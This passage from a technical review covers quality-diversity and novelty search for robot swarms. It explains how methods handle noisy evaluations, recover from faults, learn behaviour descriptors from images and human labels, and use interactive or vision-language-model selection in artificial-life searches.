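
### Why the method keeps lucky draws

In the drone study, luck affects only the cell in which a controller lands, because the fitness formula uses the controller's own numbers and gives the same result every time. Suppose a controller reaches a certain empty cell in 2% of its runs. If the search tries 100 controllers like it, once each, there is an 87% chance that at least one lands there, and the program stores the first one that does, whatever its fitness.

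The program never retests a stored controller, so the entry stays until a fitter controller lands in the same cell, and that controller may be just as lucky. A lucky arrival can also replace an elite that does belong in the cell if the arrival is gentler, and the map then loses a reliable example of that behavior.

Averaging several runs makes very lucky results rare. The 2% chance corresponds to a result about two standard deviations from the controller's own average. The average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so a result equally far from the controller's average is now more than six standard deviations away and will practically never occur. But controllers that normally land close to a border can still end up on the wrong side of it.

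Engebraaten and colleagues found signs of this bias in the controllers they had selected from the edges of the map. When they simulated each one 1,000 times, many of the stored positions lay at the extreme of what the controller produced. They suggest that MAP-Elites may favor erratic controllers because these occasionally reach cells that steadier ones do not.

When fitness is noisy too, the problem can get worse over time. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, explain that an elite with an inflated score can be displaced only by a controller with an even more inflated one, so the recorded fitness values climb to unrealistic levels. In their example, a legged robot's sensor misreads a fast four-legged walk as a three-legged one. Because this walk is faster than any true three-legged walk, it takes over the three-legged cell, and the map ends up with no way to walk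 on three legs.

A controller that entered the archive through a lucky run still produced that behavior in the simulator, so a safety analyst may want to know about it even if an operator should not rely on it.

### Newer ways to handle noise

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, redefined the goal for noisy problems. Each controller should be in the cell that matches its expected descriptor, and the QD-score should be the sum of expected fitness values. They recommend judging a search by its "corrected archive", made by re-testing every stored solution and placing it in a fresh grid, much as Engebraaten and colleagues did. Flageat and Cully take the median of 512 re-tests for each solution. For a drone repertoire of 2,031 controllers, this would require about a million simulations, five times as many as the search itself used.

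Correcting the archive afterward reveals the false entries but cannot recover good controllers that the search discarded. Several methods therefore deal with noise during the search.

| Method | How it handles luck | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Tests every new controller the same number of times, often 32 | Costly, and can reject fragile controllers that would have led to better ones |
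| Adaptive sampling | Re-tests an elite whenever a new controller challenges it | Hard to run in parallel, so it is slow |
| Archive sampling | Re-tests every stored controller in every generation | Too expensive for large maps |
| Deep-Grid | Keeps many controllers per cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them | Slow to settle on the best controllers, and weak when behavior varies a lot compared with the size of a cell |
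| Extract-ME | Re-tests a random selection of stored controllers in every generation | Does not favor controllers that behave consistently |

Extract-ME, by Flageat and colleagues, uses 25% of its tests on controllers already in the map. It removes the selected controllers, retests them, and combines the new results with the old ones. The controllers then compete for a place in the map as if they were new. Each cell also holds up to eight candidates, so another can replace the elite if the elite turns out to belong in a different cell.

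With the drone study's 200 tests per round, this would mean 150 new controllers and 50 re-tests. Over 200 rounds there would be 10,000 re-tests, or about five for each of 2,000 stored controllers, with no increase in the total number of tests. Engebraaten and colleagues similarly suggested in 2020 that stored controllers should have a "shelf-life" or be re-tested after some time in the repertoire.

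Flageat and colleagues compared Extract-ME with the other four methods and ordinary MAP-Elites on a simulated arm and three simulated walking robots, with ten runs each, and scored the corrected archives. Extract-ME matched the best method on every task and beat all the others on one, while ordinary MAP-Elites was among the worst throughout. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) also re-tests part of the archive, but for language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.

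None of these tests involved swarms. The drone results suggest that swarms would be difficult, since so many controllers changed cells. Deep-Grid did especially badly under such conditions. Extract-ME also does not specify how to handle a controller whose average is accurate but whose individual runs differ widely. Flageat and colleagues note that other methods rank controllers by consistency as well as fitness, and that their framework could include this. An operator who wants a predictable swarm might accept a somewhat less efficient controller.

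### Searching a repertoire after a fault

A repertoire can also help a damaged swarm. If half of its wheels run slow, a swarm may do badly with its usual controller and better with one that was mediocre before. Bossens and Tarapore tested this in simulation with their six foraging robots, which collect food items and bring them to a nest.

MAP-Elites builds the map before deployment, testing 10 million controllers in about a day on a 40-core computer. But the search after a fault has to be short, because each test requires running the damaged swarm for a while. Bossens and Tarapore allowed at most 30 tests for a map of roughly 500 controllers.

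Their program chooses the tests by Bayesian optimization, a method that combines earlier expectations with new results. It starts by assuming that each controller will perform as well as it did before the fault. It then repeats four steps:

1. It selects the untested controller with the highest value of μ + ασ, where μ is the expected performance, σ is the uncertainty and α sets how much the program favors uncertain options.
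2. All the robots run that controller, and the program measures how much food they collect.
3. The program compares the result with the expectation and adjusts the expectations for all the other controllers, most strongly for those with similar descriptors.
4. It reduces the uncertainty for those similar controllers.

A bad result also lowers the predictions for similar controllers, which moves the search away from a whole region of the map. Suppose the program predicts that the first controller will collect 5 food items per robot, but the damaged swarm collects 2. If a neighboring controller has a prediction of 4.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with the first, its prediction drops by half of the shortfall, to 3. The prediction for a distant controller stays at 4, which is now higher.

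Bossens and Tarapore tried faults in the proximity sensors, the ground sensors and the wheels, with 100 combinations of each. In other trials, one robot lost its controller entirely and got in the way, or all but one of the food sources disappeared. The repertoire search improved performance by up to 80% from its level when the fault occurred, and generally did better than picking controllers at random. When the search started with the same predicted performance for every controller, it needed many tests to reach what the full version achieved in its first few, so much of the benefit came from the performance figures in the map.

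In a second version, the robots can run different controllers. Each one tests a different controller and shares the result with robots that have the same fault, so a robot with a slow left wheel can end up with a different controller from one with a broken sensor. The map has no entry for such a mixed swarm, because MAP-Elites tested each controller only in swarms where every robot used it.

### Archives carried by the robots

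All of these methods build the map on a central computer. Hart, Steyven and Paechter (2018), in *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, instead gave each of 200 simulated robots its own map and let evolution continue while the robots worked. The robots collected red and blue tokens in a round arena. Each map had 225 cells, formed by dividing the greatest distance a robot had traveled from its starting point into 15 intervals and its ratio of red to blue tokens into another 15. Fitness was the number of tokens collected.

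Each robot runs one controller for a fixed period while broadcasting its map to nearby robots. It then records the result in its own map, picks a controller from the maps it has received, mutates it and starts again. Hart and colleagues tried four versions, which differ in how a robot combines the maps it receives.

After 1,000 generations, the robots' current behaviors occupied a median of 87 to 94 of the 225 cells over 30 runs, depending on the version. A comparable evolutionary method without maps reached 69, and its behaviors were bunched in the middle of the grid. The three versions that merged maps did better than the one in which a robot picked a single received map at random.

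This variety is meant to help the swarm cope with changes in its environment. A robot that collects only red tokens does poorly while both colors are available, but it can keep working if the blue ones disappear. Hart and colleagues had not yet tested whether a varied swarm handles such changes better.

Their map also differs from the others in this field because each cell stands for the behavior of one robot. It shows how varied the members of the swarm are but gives no direct information about the patterns they form together. When Hart and colleagues merged the maps of all 200 robots after a run, all 225 cells were filled. However, each entry came from a single trial, in which the robot's score also depended on what the other 199 robots were doing.

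## Learning the behavior space from images and human labels

In nearly all the studies described so far, researchers designed the behavior descriptor by hand. An alternative is to train a neural network to compute it from a picture of the swarm. The network outputs an embedding, a short list of numbers, and similar pictures have embeddings that are close together.

### Why features get harder to design

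Brown and colleagues designed their five features for robots with one sensor. Suppose a swarm of robots with two sensors forms two rings, with half the robots 10 units from the center and half 20 units away. In another swarm, the robots mill around the center at distances spread evenly from about 6.3 to 23.7 units. The average distance from the center is 15 units in both swarms. If all the robots circle in the same direction at the same speed, the swarms also match on all five features, which are the variance of that distance, the scatter and three measures of motion. A researcher could add a feature that distinguishes the two swarms, but only after learning that nested rings are possible.

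One response is to use a long list of features. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) uses five kinds of feature, two of which describe colored patches on the floor, for a total of 23 numbers per time step.

More features do not guarantee a better descriptor. In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) tested four published feature sets on six simulated behaviors. With one set and a standard similarity measure, two opposite behaviors, aggregation and dispersal, scored as more alike (0.86, where 1 means identical) than two versions of flocking (0.83). Jesus and Kuckling also trained a classifier on each set, and none identified more than half of the test samples correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing. The test was demanding, since each sample covered only half a second of motion, but even the set with every robot's exact position and velocity reached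 49.4%.

### Learning by contrast

A network can learn an embedding from examples of what is similar and what is not. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor, a positive that should lie near the anchor, and a negative that should lie farther away. The triplet loss measures how badly the network has placed them:

loss = max(0, ‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m)

where a, p and n are the embeddings of the anchor, positive and negative, and m is a margin that the researcher sets. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

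Suppose the margin is 1 and the network places the anchor at (0, 0), the positive at (0.6, 0.8) and the negative at (0, 1.5). The positive and negative are then 1 and 1.5 from the anchor, so the loss is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. The positive is closer than the negative, but not by the full margin. If training moves the positive to a distance of 0.4 and the negative to 1.6, the loss falls to zero and this triplet has no further effect. The loss therefore does not train the network to encode any differences beyond those needed to separate its triplets.

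### From simulated runs to an embedding

Mattson and Brown applied this method to swarms of 24 robots with one or two one-bit sensors. They ran each simulation for 1,200 time steps and combined the last 160 into one 50-by-50-pixel grayscale image of the robots' paths. Each pixel covers a square as wide as one robot, so finer details are lost. If every time step counts equally, the image also doesn't show which way the robots were moving. A neural network then reduced each image to five numbers, as many as in the descriptor of Brown and colleagues. The network had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and three further layers.

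The first stage of training was self-supervised and needed no human labels. Mattson and Brown simulated 10,000 random controllers and drew random pairs of images, each with an anchor and a negative. They made each positive by cropping the anchor and rotating it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The anchor and negative might show the same behavior, but Mattson and Brown thought the negative was unlikely to resemble the anchor more than the positive did.

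These alterations determine which differences the network learns to ignore. Rotating the images trains it to treat a cluster by the north wall the same as one by the east wall. This is useful for listing kinds of pattern, but not for checking where a swarm goes.

In the second stage, a person assigned some of the images to known or new classes of behavior. This is more efficient than asking the person about triplets directly. With ten labeled images in each of six classes, there are 60 possible anchors, each with 9 positives and 50 negatives, so 60 labels yield 27,000 triplets. Mattson and Brown do not state how many labels they used.

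### Filters for dull controllers

Most random controllers produce no pattern, so Mattson and Brown also filtered out unpromising ones before simulating them. They looked for three faults that are visible in the wheel speeds:

- **Slow:** all the speeds are low.
- **Passive:** the robot mostly spins in place, or reverses its previous motion when it sees another robot.
- **Neglectful:** the robot barely changes its speeds when it sees another robot.

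The filter adds up five measures of these faults, subtracts 5 for each one below its threshold, and rejects controllers with a total below 4. The sample wall-following controller, (1, 0.9, 1, 1), fails the test for neglect because seeing another robot changes only one wheel speed, by 0.1. Its high speeds still bring its total to about 4.6, so it narrowly passes.

In a sample of 1,000 one-sensor controllers, the filter removed 230 of the 777 that produced no pattern and 12 of the 223 that did. By these counts, 72% of the remaining controllers produced no pattern, although Mattson and Brown give 40.1% elsewhere in the same paper. All the known patterns survived in the sample, but the filter could still remove an unknown pattern that only a few controllers produce.

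### How well the embedding sorted known behaviors

To test the embeddings, Mattson and Brown labeled 200 further runs for each type of robot and formed every possible triplet with two runs from one class and one from another. An embedding got a triplet right if it placed the two runs from the same class closer together. Random guessing would get 50% of the triplets right.

| Descriptor | One sensor | Two sensors |
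|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 69.13% | 61.37% |
| Hand-made features | 84.65% | 67.52% |
| Network with self-supervised training | 86.51% | 72.11% |
| Network with human labels and filtering added | 88.09% | 74.33% |

The accuracy of the hand-made features fell by 17 percentage points when the robots gained a sensor, leaving them only 6 points ahead of an untrained network. The trained network lost less accuracy but still got a quarter of the two-sensor triplets wrong. Self-supervised training accounted for more than half of its lead over the hand-made features. Human labels and filtering together added about 2 points, and the results do not show how much of this came from the labels.

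### How many behaviors the searches found

Mattson and Brown then ran novelty search with the learned embedding, grouped the results with k-medoids (12 clusters for one sensor, 16 for two), and counted the different behaviors among the representatives. "Random" counts as a behavior, so the maximum is six for one sensor (the five recurring patterns plus random) and eight for two sensors, where there are two more patterns. The last two columns show how often, on average, those two patterns appeared among the 16 representatives.

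| Method | Distinct behaviors, one sensor | Distinct behaviors, two sensors | Nested cycles | Concave path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random sampling, filtered | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Novelty search, hand-made features | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Novelty search, hand-made features, filtered | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Novelty search, learned embedding | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

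With one sensor, the learned embedding had little room to improve on 5.8 out of 6. With two sensors, it found one more behavior on average than the hand-made features, or 0.8 more when both searches used the filter. The novelty search averages cover the last ten generations. Successive generations share most of their archive, so these are not ten independent tests, and a difference of this size could partly reflect luck.

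### Nested cycles and the concave path

Adding a second sensor doesn't rule out any pattern that one-sensor robots can form, because a two-sensor robot can run any one-sensor controller (a, b, c, d) as (a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d), which ignores the extra sensor. Two-sensor robots can also form new patterns, and Mattson and Brown found two that they believe nobody had seen before in computation-free robots.

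In nested cycles, one ring of robots circles inside another. In the sample controller, the second sensor points 60 degrees away from straight ahead. The outer robots respond only to their forward sensors, while the inner ones use both, which gives them a tighter circle. The outer ring holds the inner robots in the middle, where they circle without disturbing it.

In the concave path, the robots follow one another around a closed loop that bends inward in places, like the outline of a bean. Here the second sensor is only 30 degrees off center. Mattson and Brown explain that a robot turns inward when its forward sensor detects another robot, and outward when the second sensor detects one too. These alternating turns dent the loop as the robot drives forward.

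Random sampling produced the concave path once in 160 controllers, and novelty search with hand-made features also produced it. Although the search with the learned embedding was the best method overall, it never found this path.

There are at least three possible explanations. The search may never have run a controller that produces the pattern. It may have run one, but the network may have placed the dented loop so close to ordinary rings that it received a low novelty score. Or the pattern may have been in the archive but not been chosen as one of the 16 representatives. Mattson and Brown do not report where their network places the known concave path, which would help test the second explanation.

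The filter may also explain the miss, because the concave path appeared only in searches without it. But if one in 160 random controllers produces that path, a second sample of 160 would miss it 37% of the time even without a filter. Mattson and Brown acknowledge that their methods probably miss other behaviors too, so there may be more than eight.

### Descriptors that change during the search

Mattson and Brown trained their network before the search and then kept it fixed. Several methods outside swarm robotics continue training the network as the search finds new behaviors.

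AURORA, which Grillotti and Cully (2021) describe in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, typically uses an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses the data from a run into a few numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the data from them. AURORA repeats two phases:

1. It runs a quality-diversity search, using the encoder's output as the behavior descriptor.
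2. It retrains the encoder on all the stored runs, recomputes their descriptors and returns to the search.

AURORA retrains often at first and less often later, for example after rounds 10, 30, 60 and 100. Because each retraining changes the distances between behaviors, it also adjusts how different a new behavior must be to enter the archive. On three simulated tasks with single robots, AURORA did about as well as searches with hand-made descriptors. In one task, where an arm pushes a puck, the hand-made descriptor recorded only the puck's final position. AURORA used the whole path, so it could also distinguish different routes to the same place.

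AURORA's archive has no grid. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) restores one by learning a "codebook", a fixed number of reference points in the embedding. Each reference point serves as a cell, and the program keeps the best of the controllers whose embeddings are closest to that point. Training starts with runs of random controllers and continues during the search. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis tested the method on a robot arm and a mobile robot.

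Unsupervised methods like these tend to record whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what people care about. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead ask people which of two solutions is more similar to a third, and train the embedding on the answers with a triplet loss. As the search finds new solutions, the program collects more judgments and updates the embedding. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns a descriptor from human preferences and combines it with MAP-Elites. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) replaces these judgments with a language model, which writes the descriptors for a robot arm from a description of the task.

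None of these tests involved swarms. Mattson and colleagues did use a learned descriptor for swarms in 2025. They trained an encoder on videos without human labels, but they too trained it before the search.

### Can an encoder separate a behavior it has never seen?

An encoder trained on sampled behaviors may fail to distinguish an unfamiliar behavior from a familiar one, and novelty search would then soon abandon the unfamiliar one. Mattson and Brown acknowledge that their method assumes the random controllers used for training reflect the true diversity of behaviors, an assumption that is less likely to hold as the controller space grows.

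Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, explains how training can cause image classifiers to miss new classes. To tell k classes apart, a network needs only about log₂ k bits of information, or three bits for eight classes. Training encourages it to discard everything else, including details that would reveal a ninth class. Similarly, if a person labels every closed loop in a swarm "cyclic pursuit", the network learns to ignore dents in the loop. Self-supervised training carries less of this risk because it contrasts individual runs instead of classes.

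Other work on images supports the concern. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies when the pretrained network does not capture their new features. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that small weights learned in training suppress some of the useful information in the network. They detected unknown classes better by also using the features from before these weights are applied.

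Ding and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on searches by comparing an embedding trained once on random solutions with one updated during the search. They simulated human judgments using the true positions of a robot arm's tip or of a robot in a maze, so they could measure how many positions each search reached.

| Embedding | Arm, positions reached | Maze, positions reached |
|---|---|---|
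| Trained once on random solutions | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Updated during the search | 77.3% | 51.3% |
| True positions used as the descriptor | 79.5% | 52.7% |

Updating the embedding closed most of the gap. But in the maze, the search reached 51.3% of positions and the final archive covered only 27.2%, because the updated embedding still led the program to discard many truly different solutions.

Pretraining does not always hurt. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019) searched for patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid change according to their neighbors. An encoder trained beforehand on 558 patterns produced discoveries as diverse as those from an encoder trained during the search. However, half of the 558 were compact "animals", the patterns of most interest,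 which a human expert had already found. The result is therefore only weak evidence about kinds of pattern missing from the training set.

A search can also look more thorough than it is if researchers judge it by its own descriptor. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, ran Lenia searches with five descriptors, some hand-made and some learned. Each search found patterns that varied greatly by its own descriptor but little by the others. To address this, they used an encoder that can split. When its reconstructions stop improving, the program divides the patterns into two groups and trains a separate encoder for each, so that new kinds of pattern can get their own descriptor.

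Even continual training can miss new behaviors, because the encoder learns only from runs that the program stores. If the current encoder places an unfamiliar behavior close to familiar ones, the program may discard it, and the encoder can't learn to tell them apart. An autoencoder can partly guard against this, because it usually reconstructs unfamiliar data poorly. Grillotti and Cully describe an earlier method, TAXONS, that sometimes stores the runs with the largest reconstruction errors instead of those with the most novel descriptors. Mattson and Brown's network has no decoder, so it has no reconstruction error to check.

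Garrepalli's "oracle" test could show whether a swarm encoder discards the information needed to recognize a new class of behavior. The researcher trains an encoder without one known class, then uses labeled examples of that class to train a second program to identify it from the embeddings alone. If the second program fails, the encoder has probably discarded the necessary information, and a better novelty score would not help. For swarms, the concave path would be a natural class to leave out.

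## Interactive evolution and artificial-life searches

In interactive evolution, a person judges the candidates while the search is running, whereas Mattson and Brown collected human labels before their search began. Takagi's *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* defines the method as evolutionary computation with a person in place of the fitness function. The program displays some candidates, the person picks favorites, and the program breeds the next generation from those. This suits problems where people can recognize a good result but cannot write a formula for it, such as tuning a hearing aid or a synthesizer.

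The main difficulty is that people get tired, which according to Takagi limits a search to ten or twenty generations of a few candidates each. People also rate the same image differently on different occasions. Takagi considers this inconsistency less serious because the search only has to reach an area where all the candidates seem equally good to the person.

### Swarm Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama of Binghamton University applied interactive evolution to simulated swarms in a system called Swarm Chemistry. Sayama (2013), in *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms*, describes particles that can move in any direction and perceive the position and velocity of every neighbor within a certain radius. A particle with neighbors in range follows five rules:

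- **Cohesion:** it steers toward the neighbors' average position.
- **Alignment:** it steers toward their average velocity.
- **Separation:** it moves away from neighbors, most strongly from the closest.
- **Randomness:** it sometimes steers at random.
- **Self-propulsion:** it adjusts its speed toward its own normal speed.

A particle with no neighbors in range steers at random. Eight numbers set a particle's radius of perception, its normal and maximum speeds, and the strength of the five rules. Particles with the same eight numbers belong to one type, though particles cannot tell one type from another. A "recipe" lists the types in a swarm and the number of particles of each. One of Sayama's recipes mixes 222 particles of four types. The most common type perceives neighbors up to 227 pixels away and normally moves 3 pixels per step, while the rarest perceives half as far and normally moves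 18 pixels per step.

A recipe with four types requires 36 numbers, and the effects of these numbers interact so much that designing a recipe by hand is very hard. In the first version of Swarm Chemistry, the user instead watches several swarms and selects one or two. If the user selects one, the program fills the next screen with altered versions of it. If the user selects two, the program mixes their particles in one swarm. It discards the others.

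### The effects of patience and taste

A person who watches eight swarms per generation for twenty generations sees 160 swarms, while Brown and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 in one automatic search.

Sayama's group designed a second version to make better use of the user's time. It let users mutate, mix, copy or delete any swarm whenever they liked. Twenty-one people spent five minutes with each version. They rated the second one significantly higher for control, fun and overall satisfaction, but not for fatigue or the quality of the final design.

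In another experiment, 21 students worked in groups of three to design an "interesting" swarm in ten minutes, then everyone rated how "cool" each design was. Designs from the full second version scored significantly higher than those from the first, but the choice of software accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences among designs made with the same software and among the people rating them.

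The highest-rated swarms kept a clear, coherent shape, and the lowest-rated ones tended to disperse. A search guided by these ratings would probably eliminate dispersal, although dispersal is useful for covering an area.

Sayama also developed versions that need no human selection. *Swarm Systems as a Platform for Open-Ended Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sayama, 2024) describes one in which colliding particles compete, and the winner copies its recipe to the loser, sometimes with mutations. The most interesting results came when the winner was the particle with more neighbors of its own type. Groups of particles chased and absorbed one another, and large groups split in two.

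In another version, particles could switch between the types in their recipe and share information with their neighbors. Sayama's group simulated 500 random swarms for each of several combinations of abilities and described each run with 24 numbers. Switching and sharing both contributed to a wider range of behavior.

### One-bit robots of two types

In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) applied the idea of mixed swarms to computation-free robots. They simulated 24 robots, each with a single forward-facing one-bit sensor and one of two controllers. Nine numbers define such a swarm: four wheel speeds for each type, and the share of robots of the first type. With 21 possible values for each speed and five for the share, there are about 189 billion combinations, nearly a million times as many as for a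 swarm of one type.

Mattson and colleagues found 23 behaviors across all their experiments. Five were the recurring patterns already known from uniform swarms. The team believes the other 18 were new for computation-free robots, although Mattson and Brown had already reported nested cycles in robots with two sensors.

| New behavior | One type of robot | The other type |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cycles | Forms an outer ring | Forms an inner ring |
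| Segments | Forms a slow ring | Forms a fast ring of similar size |
| Eye | Forms a small ring or mill | Mills around it in a wide circle |
| Hurricane | Clusters in the center | Mills around the cluster |
| Nucleus | Forms a circle | Clusters or mills tightly inside it |
| Dipole | Forms a ring | Forms two separate mills inside it |
| Spiral | Forms a ring | Trails from the ring in tails |
| Flower | Clusters in the center | Loops outward and back like petals |
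| Flail | Clusters and jostles | Forms a line that the jostling swings around |
| Mill-following | Mills, and turns sharply inward on seeing the followers | Follows around the outside |
| Containment | Tries to disperse | Circles around to fence it in |
| Snake | Backs away from pursuers | Chases in single file |
| Site traversal | Stays almost still | Darts from one still robot to the next |
| Geometric warp | Disperses to the walls and corners | Forms a ring that slowly distorts |
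| Perimeter | Clusters or mills in the middle | Follows the walls at a distance |
| Milling and dispersal | Mills in the center | Disperses |
| Aggregation and dispersal | Clusters in the center | Disperses |
| Cyclic pursuit and dispersal | Forms a ring in the center | Disperses |

Most of these combine two patterns that uniform swarms can form, and in a few, such as the last three, the two types largely keep apart. Others depend on how the types interact. In the sample configuration for the snake, one robot spins in place until it sees another robot, then backs away. The other 23 curve right when they see no robot and left when they see one. They form a line that chases the single robot, although their sensors read 1 whether they are facing that robot or another pursuer.

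The snake also depends on the ratio of the two robot types. Mattson and colleagues point out that a search with equal numbers of each type could never have found it. For some pairs of controllers, a small change in the ratio completely changes the behavior, while other pairs behave much the same across a wide range of ratios.

### Novelty search against random sampling

Mattson and Brown had compared novelty search with a handful of random controllers, one for each cluster. In the 2023 study, Mattson and colleagues used a much stronger baseline of 5,000 random swarms, which they compared with a novelty search run for 50 generations of 100 swarms. They sorted each archive into 20 clusters and counted the distinct behaviors among the clusters' representatives.

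They repeated this with three descriptors: the five hand-made features, the learned embedding of Mattson and Brown, and 512 numbers from ResNet18, a network trained to sort ordinary images into 1,000 classes. They tested each descriptor with and without information about the robots' types, and sorted the archives with three clustering methods, for a total of 18 comparisons. Novelty search found more behaviors in ten of them and random sampling in eight.

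The table averages the results for each descriptor. "Dull" representatives are those that showed no interesting pattern.

| Descriptor | Behaviors, novelty search | Behaviors, random sampling | Dull, novelty search | Dull, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | 8.2 | 6.6 | 35% | 34% |
| Learned embedding | 7.2 | 7.1 | 48% | 34% |
| ResNet18 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 66% | 27% |

Mattson and colleagues suggest that novelty search spent much of its time on swarms that had different descriptors but looked equally disordered to a person. Two tangles of paths can be far apart in the behavior space, so the search keeps rewarding new tangles, which fill the archive and take up most of the clusters. With ResNet18, about 13 of the 20 cluster representatives were dull. Random sampling doesn't favor tangles, so its archive contained a smaller share of them.

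ResNet18 was the worst descriptor for guiding the search but the best for sorting random samples. One combination of settings that used random sampling with ResNet18 and one that used novelty search with hand-made features tied for the highest average, 8.67 behaviors. Each combination had only three trials, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Both methods also missed behaviors that were certainly possible. A mixed swarm can form a cyclic pursuit ring if both types of robot run the same controller, but this pattern appeared only twice among 2,160 representatives.

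### Showing a person the most novel swarms

Mattson and colleagues then used a person instead of clustering to identify the behaviors. After each generation of novelty search, the program displayed the three most novel swarms, and the person saved any that showed a new and interesting behavior. The saved swarms determined the list of behaviors, but saving a swarm did not affect whether it became a parent.

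This method found 16.66 behaviors on average. One comparison method was a version of Swarm Chemistry that displayed eight swarms per generation, also for 50 generations. The averages below for Swarm Chemistry and the random samples are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Swarms shown to the person | Average behaviors found | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most novel per generation | 150 | 16.66 | |
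| Swarm Chemistry | 400, including repeats | 13.0 | 28.15% |
| Random samples | 150 | 12.0 | 38.8% |
| Best automatic search | 20 | 8.67 | 91.4% |

The 91.4% advantage over automatic search is weak evidence for novelty search itself, because the person saw 150 swarms instead of 20. Even watching 150 random swarms revealed more behaviors than the best clustering of 5,000. The comparison with random samples is a better test, since the person saw the same number of swarms in both cases. The advantage in that comparison was 38.8%, but it required simulating 5,000 swarms instead of 150.

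In these experiments, the researchers themselves decided which behaviors were interesting and which counted as distinct. They also knew which patterns had turned up before, which may have helped them recognize those patterns more quickly. The averages come from three trials, and Mattson and colleagues say a study with non-experts is still needed. Fifty generations is also well beyond the limit Takagi gives for most users.

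### Scoring novelty with a vision-language model

Artificial-life researchers, who study lifelike behavior in simulations, also want to know what a given system can produce. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced human judgment with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Their method, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), mainly uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP gives each image and phrase an embedding, and places images close to phrases that describe them.

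ASAL can search in three ways:

- **For a target:** it looks for a simulation whose image is close to a phrase, such as "a caterpillar".
- **For lasting novelty:** it compares each image in a run with the most similar earlier image and favors runs in which that similarity stays low.
- **For variety:** it builds a set of simulations in which each looks as different as possible from its nearest neighbor.

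For the third kind of search, the program minimizes the average of

max ⟨z(θ), z(θ′)⟩, over all θ′ ≠ θ

where θ is the list of parameters of one simulation, θ′ is that of another in the set, z is the embedding of the resulting image, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the similarity between two embeddings. This closely resembles novelty search with k = 1.

Suppose the set contains a flock and a ring. A slightly wider ring has a similarity of 0.97 to the ring and 0.85 to the flock. A line of particles has a similarity of 0.88 to the ring and 0.90 to the flock. Only the higher similarity counts for each pattern, so the line (0.90) adds more variety than the wider ring (0.97).

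Kumar and colleagues applied this method to Boids, a classic flocking simulation, with a small neural network steering each "bird" according to its nearest neighbors. The search rediscovered flocking and found groups that snaked, circled or clumped together. When they blended the parameters of two Boids simulations in small steps, the intermediate simulations looked disordered and resembled neither original. Evolutionary search relies on similar controllers often behaving alike, but here they did not.

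In Particle Life, where several kinds of particles attract or repel one another, a search for "a caterpillar" succeeded only when there were at least 1,000 particles.

To test whether CLIP was necessary, Kumar and colleagues repeated the search for variety with DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and with raw pixels. CLIP's results looked slightly more varied than DINOv2's, and both looked much better than those from pixels. These findings may not contradict ResNet18's poor performance on robot swarms, because the studies measured different things. Kumar and colleagues judged variety by eye and didn't count distinct behaviors or compare CLIP with motion features such as scatter and rotation. ResNet18 is also an older and narrower model. It is therefore unclear whether CLIP would avoid repeated tangles of robot paths.

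### Letting a model choose

ASAL needs a person to write its target phrases. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) used a second model, Gemma-3, to write them instead. After each search, Gemma-3 receives a video of the result and proposes a new target meant to differ from the earlier ones. They tested the method on Lenia, the continuous version of the Game of Life, with nine starting phrases and eight rounds each.

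They scored novelty as 1 minus an image's similarity to the most similar earlier image in the same run. When each search aimed only at the newest target, the score averaged 0.052 and rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first round and the last. When each search had to satisfy all the targets so far, the score barely changed (0.002 ± 0.004). Some of these searches got stuck. In one that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

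A model can also replace the person as the selector. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing their favorites and building on one another's work. They had vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the choices instead. Each experiment produced 2,000 pictures, and they repeated it six times.

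| Who made the choices | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Match to common objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Model, 25% random actions | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

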